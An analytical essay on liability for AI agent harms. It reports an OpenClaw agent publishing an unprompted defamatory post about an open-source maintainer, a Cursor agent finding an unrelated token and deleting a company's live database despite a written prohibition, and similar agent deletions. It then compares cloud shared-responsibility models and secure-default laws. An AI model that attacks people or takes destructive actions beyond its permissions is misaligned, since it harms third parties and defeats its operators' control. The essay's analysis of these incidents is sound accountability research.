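Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account in the name of MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) recounts that the code was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh rejected it. PC Gamer reports that the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a post on its blog. According to quotations in 404 Media, the post named Shambaugh, accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code only because an AI agent had submitted it.

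Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his site, The Shamblog. The agent's post about him was about 1,100 words long and got facts wrong. The agent later published an apology and went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. Whoever installs it decides what it can access. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a long-running system that keeps its state between sessions and can browse the web, send messages and run tools.

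The person who ran this agent, its operator, came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about the work and manage its own schedule. Their daily messages to it were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the usual reply was something like "you respond, dont ask me". By the operator's account, they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared, and afterwards told the agent only to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the post, which the operator has not explained. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

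Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence for the first is the agent's activity, which The Shamblog shows continuing at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. But the operator is anonymous, has released no private logs and has an obvious interest in blaming the software. These are one man's guesses, though he considered an uninstructed attack more likely despite having every reason to want a human culprit.

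If somebody ordered the attack, that person is responsible and the configuration file hardly matters. It is harder to say who is responsible if Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right.

### Who wrote the personality file

An instruction file called SOUL.md defines an OpenClaw agent's character. The version the operator published instructed the agent to have strong opinions, push back against anyone who tried to "bully or intimidate" it, and support free speech. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file looked. It contained none of the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards and no instruction to attack anyone.

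The file had several authors, and only some of its lines are easy to trace.

| Line in the published file | Probable source |
|---|---|
| "This file is yours to evolve" | OpenClaw's default template |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The operator, judging by the spelling; the template has "You're becoming someone" at this point |
| "Brevity is mandatory"; "Swear when it lands" | Adapted from a prompt for livelier agents by Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator |
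| "Champion Free Speech" | Probably a person, since the line misspells "amendment"; the operator doesn't know when it appeared |
| "Don't stand down" | Unknown; the operator doesn't know when it appeared |

The published file lacks two instructions that were in the default template in early 2026: to take care with anything public and, when in doubt, to ask before acting externally. The operator may have deleted them, or the agent may have, since the template has a line inviting it to revise the file. Steinberger's prompt included an instruction to delete every rule that sounded corporate, which may be why they are missing.

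The file also required the agent to tell the user about any change to it. A user who was told could object, but nothing in the software enforced this requirement. Nobody has published a dated history of the file, so it isn't certain that the agent was reading this version on the day of the attack.

### What each party could have done

The operator controlled nearly everything that mattered, and could edit the file, choose the accounts, review posts before publication and switch the agent off. Reading a 1,100-word post takes about five minutes. The operator had also considered risk, and ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine to keep their own personal data from leaking. This did not protect anyone else, because the agent still had a public blog and a GitHub account.

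The operator probably could not have foreseen this particular attack on a named person. But somebody who calls a project a social experiment expects uncertain results, and the people this agent dealt with had not agreed to take part. Any doubt about foresight ended when the agent reported the angry reaction. The operator then knew what the agent had done and left it running.

The OpenClaw project, which controlled the template and the design, let an agent rewrite its own personality and publish under its own name without a person's approval. Its main caution about public posts was a sentence that the user or the agent could delete. The project could have required approval for personality changes and public posts by default. The argument against this default is that people choose OpenClaw for its independence. Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido, who argues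 that a safe OpenClaw would just be ChatGPT with extra steps.

An approval step would probably not have protected Shambaugh either, because an operator who writes "dont ask me" would very likely have switched it off. The step would still have made the operator's responsibility much clearer, since they would have had to deliberately remove a protection rather than fail to add one.

The model developers' responsibility is the hardest to assess because the operator switched among models from several providers. The operator said this was meant to keep any one company from seeing everything the agent was doing. Nobody has established which model wrote the attack, so nobody can tell which company's training fell short. The switching also made it harder for any provider to notice a pattern across weeks of activity.

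That excuse is weaker for the model that wrote the post, which presumably had the rejected code, the research on Shambaugh and the personality file in its context. Developers can't train models to refuse all harsh writing about named people, since reviewers and journalists legitimately produce it every day. But no user had asked for this post, and no person had read it. A developer could train a model to stop and ask in that situation, and the published rules on whose instructions a model should follow already tend to support that. The model's developer, whoever it was, bears more blame because such a mild file was enough to lead to the post.

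### Many hands, or one owner

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this kind of muddle in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which identifies four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do. The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that no one person seems to have caused the harm. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and software companies claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

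The Rathbun case fits her list well. SOUL.md had several authors. The operator wrote that they did not know why MJ Rathbun "decided" to post the attack, which blames the software. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave nobody who can explain what happened, submit to judgment and face consequences. They call this constitutive unaccountability, and they say no amount of effort will fix it unless the arrangement changes. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 questions, each meant to detect one condition of it. They applied these to OpenClaw, using its documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's account of the attack, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not detect were people deferring to the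 machine's judgment, claims that the system is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

The count of 17 is less damning than it sounds. Several questions ask whether the AI system itself is a person or can learn from punishment, and the answer is no for every agent, as it is for ordinary machines. Four of the answers cite OpenClaw's MIT licence, a standard open-source licence. Its disclaimer is addressed to people who use the software, and Shambaugh was not acting as a user. Whether he could claim against the project depends on tort law, not the licence alone. The researchers call OpenClaw the most autonomous agent system publicly documented and acknowledge that choosing it may partly explain the high score.

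Their best observation is that earlier work on blaming machines assumed people could see both that the system was artificial and who ran it, but in this case the operator stayed hidden. The only visible actor was the agent, which had a human-sounding name, a blog and social media accounts. People who came across its blog first had nobody else to credit or blame. Comments siding with the agent appeared mainly in discussions that linked directly to the blog.

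A computer science professor interviewed by the researchers compared an agent to a dog. "If a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the ..." he said, because you would sue the owner. On this view, whoever acquired MJ Rathbun is responsible for the harm it did, because they gave the agent its temperament, let it run unsupervised and left it running after it had harmed someone. A dog's owner is responsible even if they never ordered the bite, and even though a breeder and a trainer also shaped the animal.

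One argument against this, made in a GitHub comment from the agent's own account, is that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, and a model's text is not testimony about who was at fault. The argument is also wrong, because the operator could have shut the agent down at any time, which is more control than most dog owners have over their dogs.

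The comparison with a dog fails in two places. A dog's owner usually lives nearby, while this operator was able to stay anonymous. The OpenClaw project also gave the agent written permission to revise its own temperament, so it bears more responsibility than a dog breeder would. Neither point excuses the operator. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a society can assign liability to people regardless of fault, though this changes the existing arrangement. Shambaugh similarly wants operators to be liable, agents to be traceable to their owners, and platforms to enforce both. "No one to blame" is therefore too strong for this case, because the operator was to blame even though Shambaugh could not find out who it was.

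### A written prohibition that failed

On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the software when it ran into a login problem. It went looking for an access token (a digital key) and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the company hosting it. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to vanish too. The next morning, rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were.

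Crane then asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and quoted a rule never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Crane presented this reply as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such systems generate text from patterns and may produce the apology a user seems to want.

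The prohibition is less clear than the headlines suggested. The quoted rule covers Git commands, but the agent deleted the volume through a request to Railway. Any sensible employee would see that the rule's purpose covered both, but a program enforcing it word for word would have allowed the deletion. It's also uncertain who wrote the rule. Crane says only that the agent's quotations were consistent with both his project's rules and Cursor's standing instructions to the model.

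Crane blamed Cursor for failing to keep its agent within its rules, but he blamed Railway more. Railway had let a single request delete live data without confirmation, and he had created the token only to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could delete anything. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By this account, the customer was responsible for both the agent and the token.

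Railway conceded more in its longer explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Writing for the company, Abdelwahab said that its service had honoured a properly authenticated request, as it would for any customer's script. He added that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. This partly contradicts Crane's claim that every token was all-powerful, though the token types Abdelwahab lists mostly differ in which projects they reach, not in what they can do there. A token limited to the test version would probably have prevented the disaster, but Crane apparently had no simple way to get one that could only manage web addresses.

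Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The older route that the agent used had no such delay, and Railway added one within days. Railway also recovered the data from separate disaster backups, which Cooper said took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Railway said it had not responded earlier because a support engineer thought somebody was already handling the request (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

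Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor, whose agent had deleted the database, or from Anthropic by the time the data was recovered (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Crane said he would write separately about the model's share of the blame.

Railway was probably the cheapest cost avoider for the deletion itself. It had already built the 48-hour delay and needed only to extend it to one more route, which would have protected every customer. PocketOS could have moved the token with little effort, but only if it had known what the token could do, and Railway was best placed to tell it. PocketOS has less excuse for keeping no recent copy of its data with another company. PocketOS was also the deployer, as the AI Incident Database classifies it, and ran an agent on a machine where the agent could find that token.

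By default, Cursor now asks before running terminal commands. If the same was true in April, then somebody at PocketOS had relaxed the setting, somebody approved the command, or Cursor's check failed. Crane didn't specify which in the post. The answer would affect Cursor's share of the responsibility, because only a failed check would be a clear defect in the tool.

In two similar cases, the parties divided the blame quite differently. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's live database during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable", and Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. Masad could hardly blame anyone else, because Replit supplied both the agent and the hosting. In March 2026 Claude Code deleted the live database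 of DataTalks.Club, an online course site. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent. According to Chandler, Grigorev then added backups, tested them daily and switched on deletion protection at his hosting provider, but none of his precautions involved changing Claude Code.

### Whether vendors present these files as safeguards

Crane's case against Cursor depends on what Cursor had led him to expect. He quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might damage live systems. He had written explicit safety rules and paid for the best model available, and he believed he had done what such vendors recommend. But a guardrail that stops a command is software, whereas Cursor's page on rules files describes their contents only as guidance for the model.

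Other vendors' manuals also distinguish written instructions from enforced controls. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code treats CLAUDE.md as context, not as enforced configuration, and that users should block actions through settings. OpenClaw's security pages describe instructions in a prompt as soft guidance and point users to sandboxing and approvals for enforcement. A careful reader would therefore know that writing "never" in a file does not guarantee that the agent will comply.

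The way vendors sell and label these files suggests otherwise. Cursor calls its instruction files "rules", and people reasonably expect rules to be binding. Vendors also write prohibitions into their own standing instructions to the model. If Cursor wrote part of the rule that failed at PocketOS, it was relying on the same kind of sentence as its customer and can hardly call the customer naive for doing so. Crane concluded that such text is "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real limits belong in the systems an agent can reach.

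Cursor has accepted fault for failing to enforce a restriction it advertised. Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. The user was working in Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as keeping the agent read-only until the user approves a plan. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the tool enforced that mode. When a model disregards an instruction in a rules file, however, there is no software bug for the vendor to fix.

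The distinction also affects how much a file should count for or against the person who wrote it. A prohibition is good evidence that the user did not want the harm, but it's a poor precaution if the user knows that the model may ignore it. One example is Tom's warning in the ferry firm's AGENTS.md that agents must stay away from the live booking database. Removing the database password from the machines where agents run would protect the passengers far better. The MJ Rathbun file did not order an attack, but its operator can't dismiss it as harmless, because people write these files expecting them to change what an agent does.

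When a user writes that an agent must never do something, the vendor's tool could display a notice that the sentence is only advice and offer a setting that enforces it. This would work well for rules about particular commands or folders, but less well for "never guess", which no setting can enforce. It might not have stopped the request to Railway either, because the agent sent it with a common program that developers use for many harmless tasks.

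## How cloud providers and customers came to divide responsibility

The argument between Railway and PocketOS over an access token that could delete too much repeated an old dispute between cloud providers and their customers. Providers rent out computers and storage, and customers decide what to run there and who can access it. When data leaks, the provider can point to the customer's settings, and the customer can point to the provider's design. The industry responded with the shared responsibility model, in which a provider publishes how it divides security duties between itself and its customers. Agent vendors who leave configuration files to the user are making a similar argument.

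Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and the software that lets many customers share one machine. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers their data, their programs and the firewall settings on the servers they rent.

The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A customer who rents a bare server must update its operating system, secure every program on it and set its firewall. With S3, AWS's storage service, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer still looks after the data, the encryption options and the permissions. If the ferry firm keeps its passenger list in S3, AWS is responsible for keeping thieves out of the data centre, but the firm is responsible if Tom sets the storage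 so that anyone on the internet can read the list.

This makes good sense, because AWS cannot tell a passenger list from a timetable the firm wants to make public. But AWS wrote the division itself, and the division barely covers default settings. Tom sets the permissions, while AWS decides which permissions exist, how its screens explain them and what applies if Tom changes nothing. AWS lists configuration as a shared duty, but only in the sense that each side configures its own equipment. The division also doesn't settle who bears the losses when one side fails to do its work.

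### Capital One

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One announced that a hacker had taken personal data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. Few companies had committed so fully to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Fortune (2019) reported that the bank had run eight data centres of its own in 2014 and planned to have none by the end of 2020.

The journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2019) traced the Capital One breach partly to a misconfigured open-source firewall that the bank ran on its AWS servers. The hacker got the server to pass a request to an internal AWS service that gives programs temporary keys to the customer's other resources. Engineers call this attack server-side request forgery. The hacker then used the keys to reach the bank's stored data. Capital One controlled the firewall's settings and what the keys could open, while AWS controlled how readily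 its service issued them.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted first, fining Capital One $80 million on 6 August 2020. It found that the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before moving major operations to the public cloud and had not corrected the deficiencies in time (OCC 2020). The law firm Fox Rothschild (2020) lists weak network security controls among the failings. Another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, describes the fine in *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) as the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach. The fine went to the Treasury. Customers sued both Capital One and Amazon, and in 2021 the bank agreed to pay $190 million to settle.

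The OCC was judging a bank it supervised and did not rule on Amazon's share of the fault, so the fine is not a finding that the customer alone was at fault. The OCC also faulted the bank for how it had prepared its whole move to the cloud, a broader failing than one bad firewall setting.

Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren had already asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate Amazon in October 2019. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a release from Wyden's office, they argue that Amazon "knew, or should have known" of the weakness and kept selling a defective service. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, their evidence was that Google had built in a mandatory protection in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and that a researcher had given the first prominent demonstration of the attack in 2014.

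Amazon called the letter baseless. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, had told Wyden in August that the attack began with the bank's misconfigured firewall, and that permissions "likely broader than intended" made it worse. Amazon said that the forged request was only a later step and that the hacker could have used another method instead.

Amazon may be right about that, but nobody has shown which other method would have worked. AWS's own statements also weaken its case. In November 2019, weeks after the senators' letter, it released a safer version of the key service. According to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, the new version would stop attackers from reaching the keys through a misconfigured firewall in the vast majority of cases. It would very probably have blocked the route this hacker took. The bank was still at fault,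 because its firewall and permissions were both wrong, but a better design could have kept its mistake from becoming a breach.

Amazon had also begun to do some of its customers' work. CIO Dive reports that Schmidt promised to scan the internet for customers' misconfigured firewalls, although AWS's own division of responsibility leaves firewall settings to the customer.

### An optional protection that few people used

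AWS described the old version of the key service as "fully secure" and left both versions switched on, letting customers choose between them. It recommended that customers require the new version, but most did not do so for years.

The best figures come from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and draws its data from its own customers. Datadog Security Labs estimated that as many as 93% of AWS servers did not enforce the safer version in September 2022, nearly three years after its release. It later found that 21% enforced it in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that the share reached about half in 2025, with older servers lagging.

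AWS gradually made the safer version of its metadata service the default over the same period. *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) announces that servers launched through AWS's quick-start page would use only the safer version from that November, and that newly released server types would do so from mid-2024. The post doesn't mention Capital One, so the breach may not have been the reason. Customers can still turn the old version back on. They can also set a default for their whole account, but AWS notes that this doesn't change existing servers.

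These changes and customers' own efforts probably both contributed to the rise in adoption, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, AWS's rivals Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud enforced similar protection by default, so their customers did not have to know that the danger existed.

Default settings matter just as much for the keys that let programs use AI models. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Azure creates its AI resources with long-lived keys enabled, and that 97% of organisations using those resources leave the keys enabled. On AWS's Bedrock service, only 17% of organisations use the equivalent keys. The figures are not fully comparable, because the Azure figure counts keys that are available and the Bedrock figure counts keys in use. Still, it seems unlikely that all of those Azure customers made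 a deliberate decision to keep the keys.

### Open storage and stolen passwords

For years companies exposed private files by leaving Amazon's S3 storage open to the internet. In June 2017 a security researcher found that the political data firm Deep Root Analytics had exposed data on 198 million American voters this way. The firm took full responsibility and traced the exposure to a recent change in its access settings.

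That explanation was plausible, because S3 storage has always been private by default, as AWS's *Heads-Up* notes. *Heads-Up* also announces that AWS will apply a further protection by default, a block on any later setting that would open the storage to the public. The block had been optional since 2018. AWS (2023) began applying it to all new storage on 5 April 2023 and had reached every region by 28 April. A customer who wants public files must now remove the block first. Tafani-Dereeper compares such measures to a roadside barrier, which keeps the car from going over the edge when the driver misses the turn.

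In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to get into customers' accounts at Snowflake, whose service stores and analyses other companies' data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that about 165 customers received warnings, and that some of the passwords had been stolen as early as November 2020. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, found that malicious software had taken the passwords from machines Snowflake did not own, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. According to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*, the thieves targeted accounts without multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

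Under the usual division of responsibility, the customers were at fault because they lost their passwords, failed to change them for years and did not use multi-factor authentication. But Snowflake had allowed a password alone to open an account containing millions of people's records. It did not give administrators a setting to require multi-factor authentication for all their users until July 2024, after the thefts.

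Snowflake then decided to stop everyone from signing in with a password alone, and first planned to do so by November 2025. A later schedule, Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, starts in September 2025 with people who use its web interface and reaches new users in mid-2026. Snowflake moved final enforcement from August to October 2026 because some customers found the original dates hard to meet. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) says a password alone may still suit some uses but is no longer rigorous enough for many customers.

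| Protection | When customers could choose it | When it became the default or compulsory | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer key service on AWS servers | November 2019 | Mid-2024, for newly released server types | Existing servers; customers who turn the old version back on |
| Block on public AWS storage | 2018 | April 2023, for new storage | Older storage; customers who remove the block |
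| Second login factor at Snowflake | Before the 2024 thefts | In stages, with a final date of October 2026 | Programs, which must stop using passwords altogether |

The providers had a legitimate reason to go slowly. Many customers had written programs that relied on the old key service, and a program cannot read a code from a phone, so a sudden change would have stopped those programs from working. That is a good argument for sparing existing customers for a while, but a much weaker one for starting new customers on the less safe setting, since they have no programs that depend on the old service.

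### What customers could reasonably have avoided

The senators asked whether Amazon's conduct was an "unfair" practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Since 1994, the Act has allowed a practice to be found unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

To apply the condition about avoidance, courts consider whether people had a free and informed choice. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a company whose website let fraudsters create cheques drawn on other people's bank accounts. The company argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm, but the court held that the company had also caused harm by sending out cheques without properly verifying who had ordered them. An attacker's involvement therefore doesn't automatically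 excuse whoever built the tool.

In the Capital One case, whether the consumer could have avoided the injury depends on who counts as the consumer. The bank could have avoided it, since it had engineers, AWS's guidance and control over its own permissions, but the 106 million people whose data it held could do nothing, and probably few of them knew that Amazon was involved. Amazon's best defence against them would be the one it gave the press, that the hacker would have got the data anyway. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but doesn't seem to have brought a case, so nobody has tested either side's argument.

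The FTC has acted over a default setting, though. In 2016 it settled a complaint against ASUS, which makes home routers. One feature let people share files from a drive plugged into the router, and by default it opened the drive to anyone on the internet. A careful owner could have picked a safer option during setup, but the FTC alleged that owners could not reasonably have avoided the injury. The settlement is not a ruling, and ASUS had other failings, such as being slow to fix security flaws. Even so, the complaint suggests that offering a safer option is not enough if ordinary people have no reason to look for it.

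Agent users fare very differently under this test. Someone who turns off every permission prompt after a plain warning has made an informed choice. Ines could avoid the harm by reading the settings file, but she has little reason to expect it, because the trust prompt she accepts doesn't mention the helper programs about to start. The ferry firm's passengers can neither avoid the harm nor expect it. A vendor could still argue, under the condition about benefits, that the time users would lose to stricter defaults would outweigh the harm prevented.

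### Versions of the model for AI

Microsoft has adapted the cloud model of shared responsibility to AI by dividing an AI system into three layers. The platform is the model and the computers it runs on. The application is the software around the model, including its plugins and data connections. Usage is how people use the system, including staff training and access rules. A customer who runs a model on rented servers is responsible for most of the system, while one who subscribes to a finished product such as Microsoft's Copilot leaves the platform and much of the application to Microsoft. In both cases, the customer is responsible for most of the usage layer.

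An AGENTS.md file is hard to place in this scheme. Its wording looks like usage, because somebody in the customer's project wrote or accepted it. But the tool loads any such file it finds and passes the text to the model as if the user had typed it, and that rule belongs to the application. When Codex followed a file that nobody at the customer had put in the Downloads folder, the problem came from that rule, and training staff would have been an indirect way to address it.

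Google calls its approach "shared fate", a phrase it still uses in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. Under this approach, a provider should help customers with their part of security as well as handling its own. Google offers secure defaults and ready-made configurations, and in 2021 it began putting customers in touch with insurers who use information about each customer's cloud settings to price cover. This is more helpful than a list of the customer's duties. But the insurers carry the risk and the customer pays the premium, so Google's stake is mainly that a breach is bad for its business.

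In November 2025, AWS published a framework that sorts agents into four levels by how much they can do without a person, and recommends more controls at each higher level. The framework helps customers judge how much protection an agent needs, but it gives much less guidance on whether the customer or the vendor should provide it.

### Where agents differ from cloud servers

The cloud comparison works fairly well for settings files. Like a storage permission, a line in a settings file has the same effect every time, so a vendor can document it and a customer can test it. The main complaint in both cases is that people cannot easily tell what a setting permits, and a provider can make this easier with clearer screens and safer defaults.

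This division of responsibility works badly for instruction files. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the files' effect varied widely with the project, the editor and the model. Blaming a customer for a wrong configuration requires knowing what the right one was, and nobody can be sure of that for a sentence in a rules file. A customer can write a clear instruction, as PocketOS's founder believed he had, and still get the wrong result.

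Outsiders can also change an agent's files far more easily than a customer's cloud permissions. A stranger would have to break in to change a bank's permissions, but could get a sentence into the ferry firm's AGENTS.md by including it in a useful fix. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes developers at one company who trusted existing cloud protections to contain their agent. Those protections had been used for ordinary programs, whereas an agent writes and runs new code in response to outside text.

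The OCC could reasonably expect Capital One to assess the risks of moving to the cloud, because a large bank employs people to do that, but an agent's user may be one person who has just installed it. AWS also has small customers and divides responsibility the same way for customers of every size, so this weakness of the model partly predates agents. Agents make it worse because a person can now set up software that holds passwords and runs commands without the knowledge that renting and configuring a server used to require.

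The cloud model also divides responsibility between only two parties, while an agent's work may involve several. A published division of responsibility between Cursor and its users would not have settled whether Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, should delay deletions.

AI vendors can change existing users' settings more easily than AWS could, which favours stricter demands on them. AWS left existing servers alone because a change might break them, and some customers run the same server for years. Claude Code updates itself by default, so Anthropic can give most existing users a safer setting within days. But Anthropic cannot scan users' laptops for bad configurations as AWS scans the internet for misconfigured firewalls, and few users would want it to.

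### What a small firm can do for itself

Customers still have some duties. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested what happens when a small firm doesn't tell its agent what it may do. The firm was an invented Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who worked two days a month, and nobody in charge of security. Its agent had to send quarterly results to clients, using a database of 415 made-up contacts. In the main test, only 14 of them were current clients of the right class who had agreed to marketing.

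Voroshilov wrote two versions of the agent's standing instructions. One gave the task and the three conditions a recipient had to meet, while the other described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. With both versions, a simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to break a rule.

| Standing instructions | Runs in which the agent searched too widely | Runs in which it wrote to someone ineligible |
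|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as 4 breaches against 13 would occur by chance in about one in 400 such experiments. The abstract reports a wider gap, 2 breaches against 13, because its lower number comes from a test with three complaints instead of six. In the worst run, the agent wrote to 220 people. According to the abstract, 94% of them had given no demonstrable consent, but the paper's own count is 131, or 60%. The 94% figure fits the share who were ineligible for any reason.

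The paper's subtitle is "Deployment Practice, Not Model Capability, Determines Agentic Compliance". The wording of the instructions clearly mattered, but the experiment can't show whether it mattered more than the choice of model, because nearly every run used one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The only two runs on a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, both used the vague instructions and hit a step limit before finishing. Voroshilov also scored the results himself and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. He tested one task at one imaginary firm, and says he is not estimating how often real agents break the rules.

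Still, the result is good evidence that the deployer has a duty to state which of its contacts have agreed to marketing. A vendor cannot know this, and the firm can write it down in a sentence. The firm's records matter too. Even in ten runs with no pressure from the manager, the agent wrote to between one and five people whose eligibility the firm could not prove, because the records contained contradictory duplicate entries that no change to the tool's defaults would have corrected.

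Voroshilov calls each of his controls sufficient on its own, but an agent given only the written conditions still broke them 4 times in 15. The unlawful messages stopped when software checked each recipient before the agent could send anything, even with the vague instructions. The check refused between 2 and 12 attempts per run. It also slowed the work, and in two runs the agent reached nobody, so the firm needed the written conditions as well as the check. Voroshilov says that neither takes a security engineer. However, he built the simulated email tool himself and could put a check anywhere in it, while a real firm of 38 people can add one only if the vendor's tool allows it.

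## Laws that already require secure defaults

AWS and Snowflake chose when to turn a protection on for everyone, and both took years. For some products, manufacturers no longer have that choice because the law requires secure defaults. The first such laws cover passwords on household devices. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most commercial software supplied in Europe, including coding agents.

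### Bans on shared default passwords

Many early internet-connected cameras and routers shipped with the same login, often "admin". In 2016 the malicious program Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about 60 such logins, and attackers then used the devices to knock popular websites offline. *Calif. IoT Cybersecurity Client Advisory* (2019), a note from the law firm HWG, describes the rules on weak default logins that California adopted in response to such problems.

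The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), in force since January 2020, requires anyone who makes connected devices for sale in the state to give them reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the manufacturer can meet this duty by giving every unit its own password or by making the user create a new login before using the device for the first time. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* includes a later alternative, a security label that requires independent testing or certification. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so an owner whose camera is hijacked cannot sue under it.

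The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied since 29 April 2024 to manufacturers, importers and sellers of connected consumer devices. Passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user, and a unique password must not be easy to guess from a serial number. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

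It is hard to tell how much either law has achieved, because old devices stay in use for years and a company that sells one model worldwide may have changed it for other reasons. Attackers also get in through unpatched flaws, which a password rule doesn't fix. But the rule is easy to check, because an inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords.

Neither law covers a coding agent. California's law applies to physical devices and creates no duty for unaffiliated software that a user adds to them. The British law applies to consumer devices but excludes most ordinary computers. California's second option, which requires the user to create a password, is still a useful model for a trust prompt because the user cannot get past it by just pressing Enter.

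### Whether a coding agent is a covered product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to any "product with digital elements" supplied commercially in the EU whose foreseeable use involves a connection to a device or network. The term includes software sold or given away without hardware. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give a program downloaded from a website as an example. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor's editor fit that description. The Act applies even though their makers are American and some of the tools are free to download.

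The model usually runs on a remote server. The Act treats remote processing as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product needs it for one of its functions. Anthropic's servers are therefore probably part of Claude Code. When Cursor sends the same request to Anthropic, the model looks more like an outside service, because another company built it. *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Integrated Components and Dependencies*, a summary by the compliance vendor Sorena, explains that a manufacturer must still assess the risks of such a service and reduce them through its own product's design.

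An agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers may fall outside the Act, because the European Commission does not count standalone cloud services as products. Two agents that read the same AGENTS.md could therefore fall under different rules, depending on whether the user installed a program.

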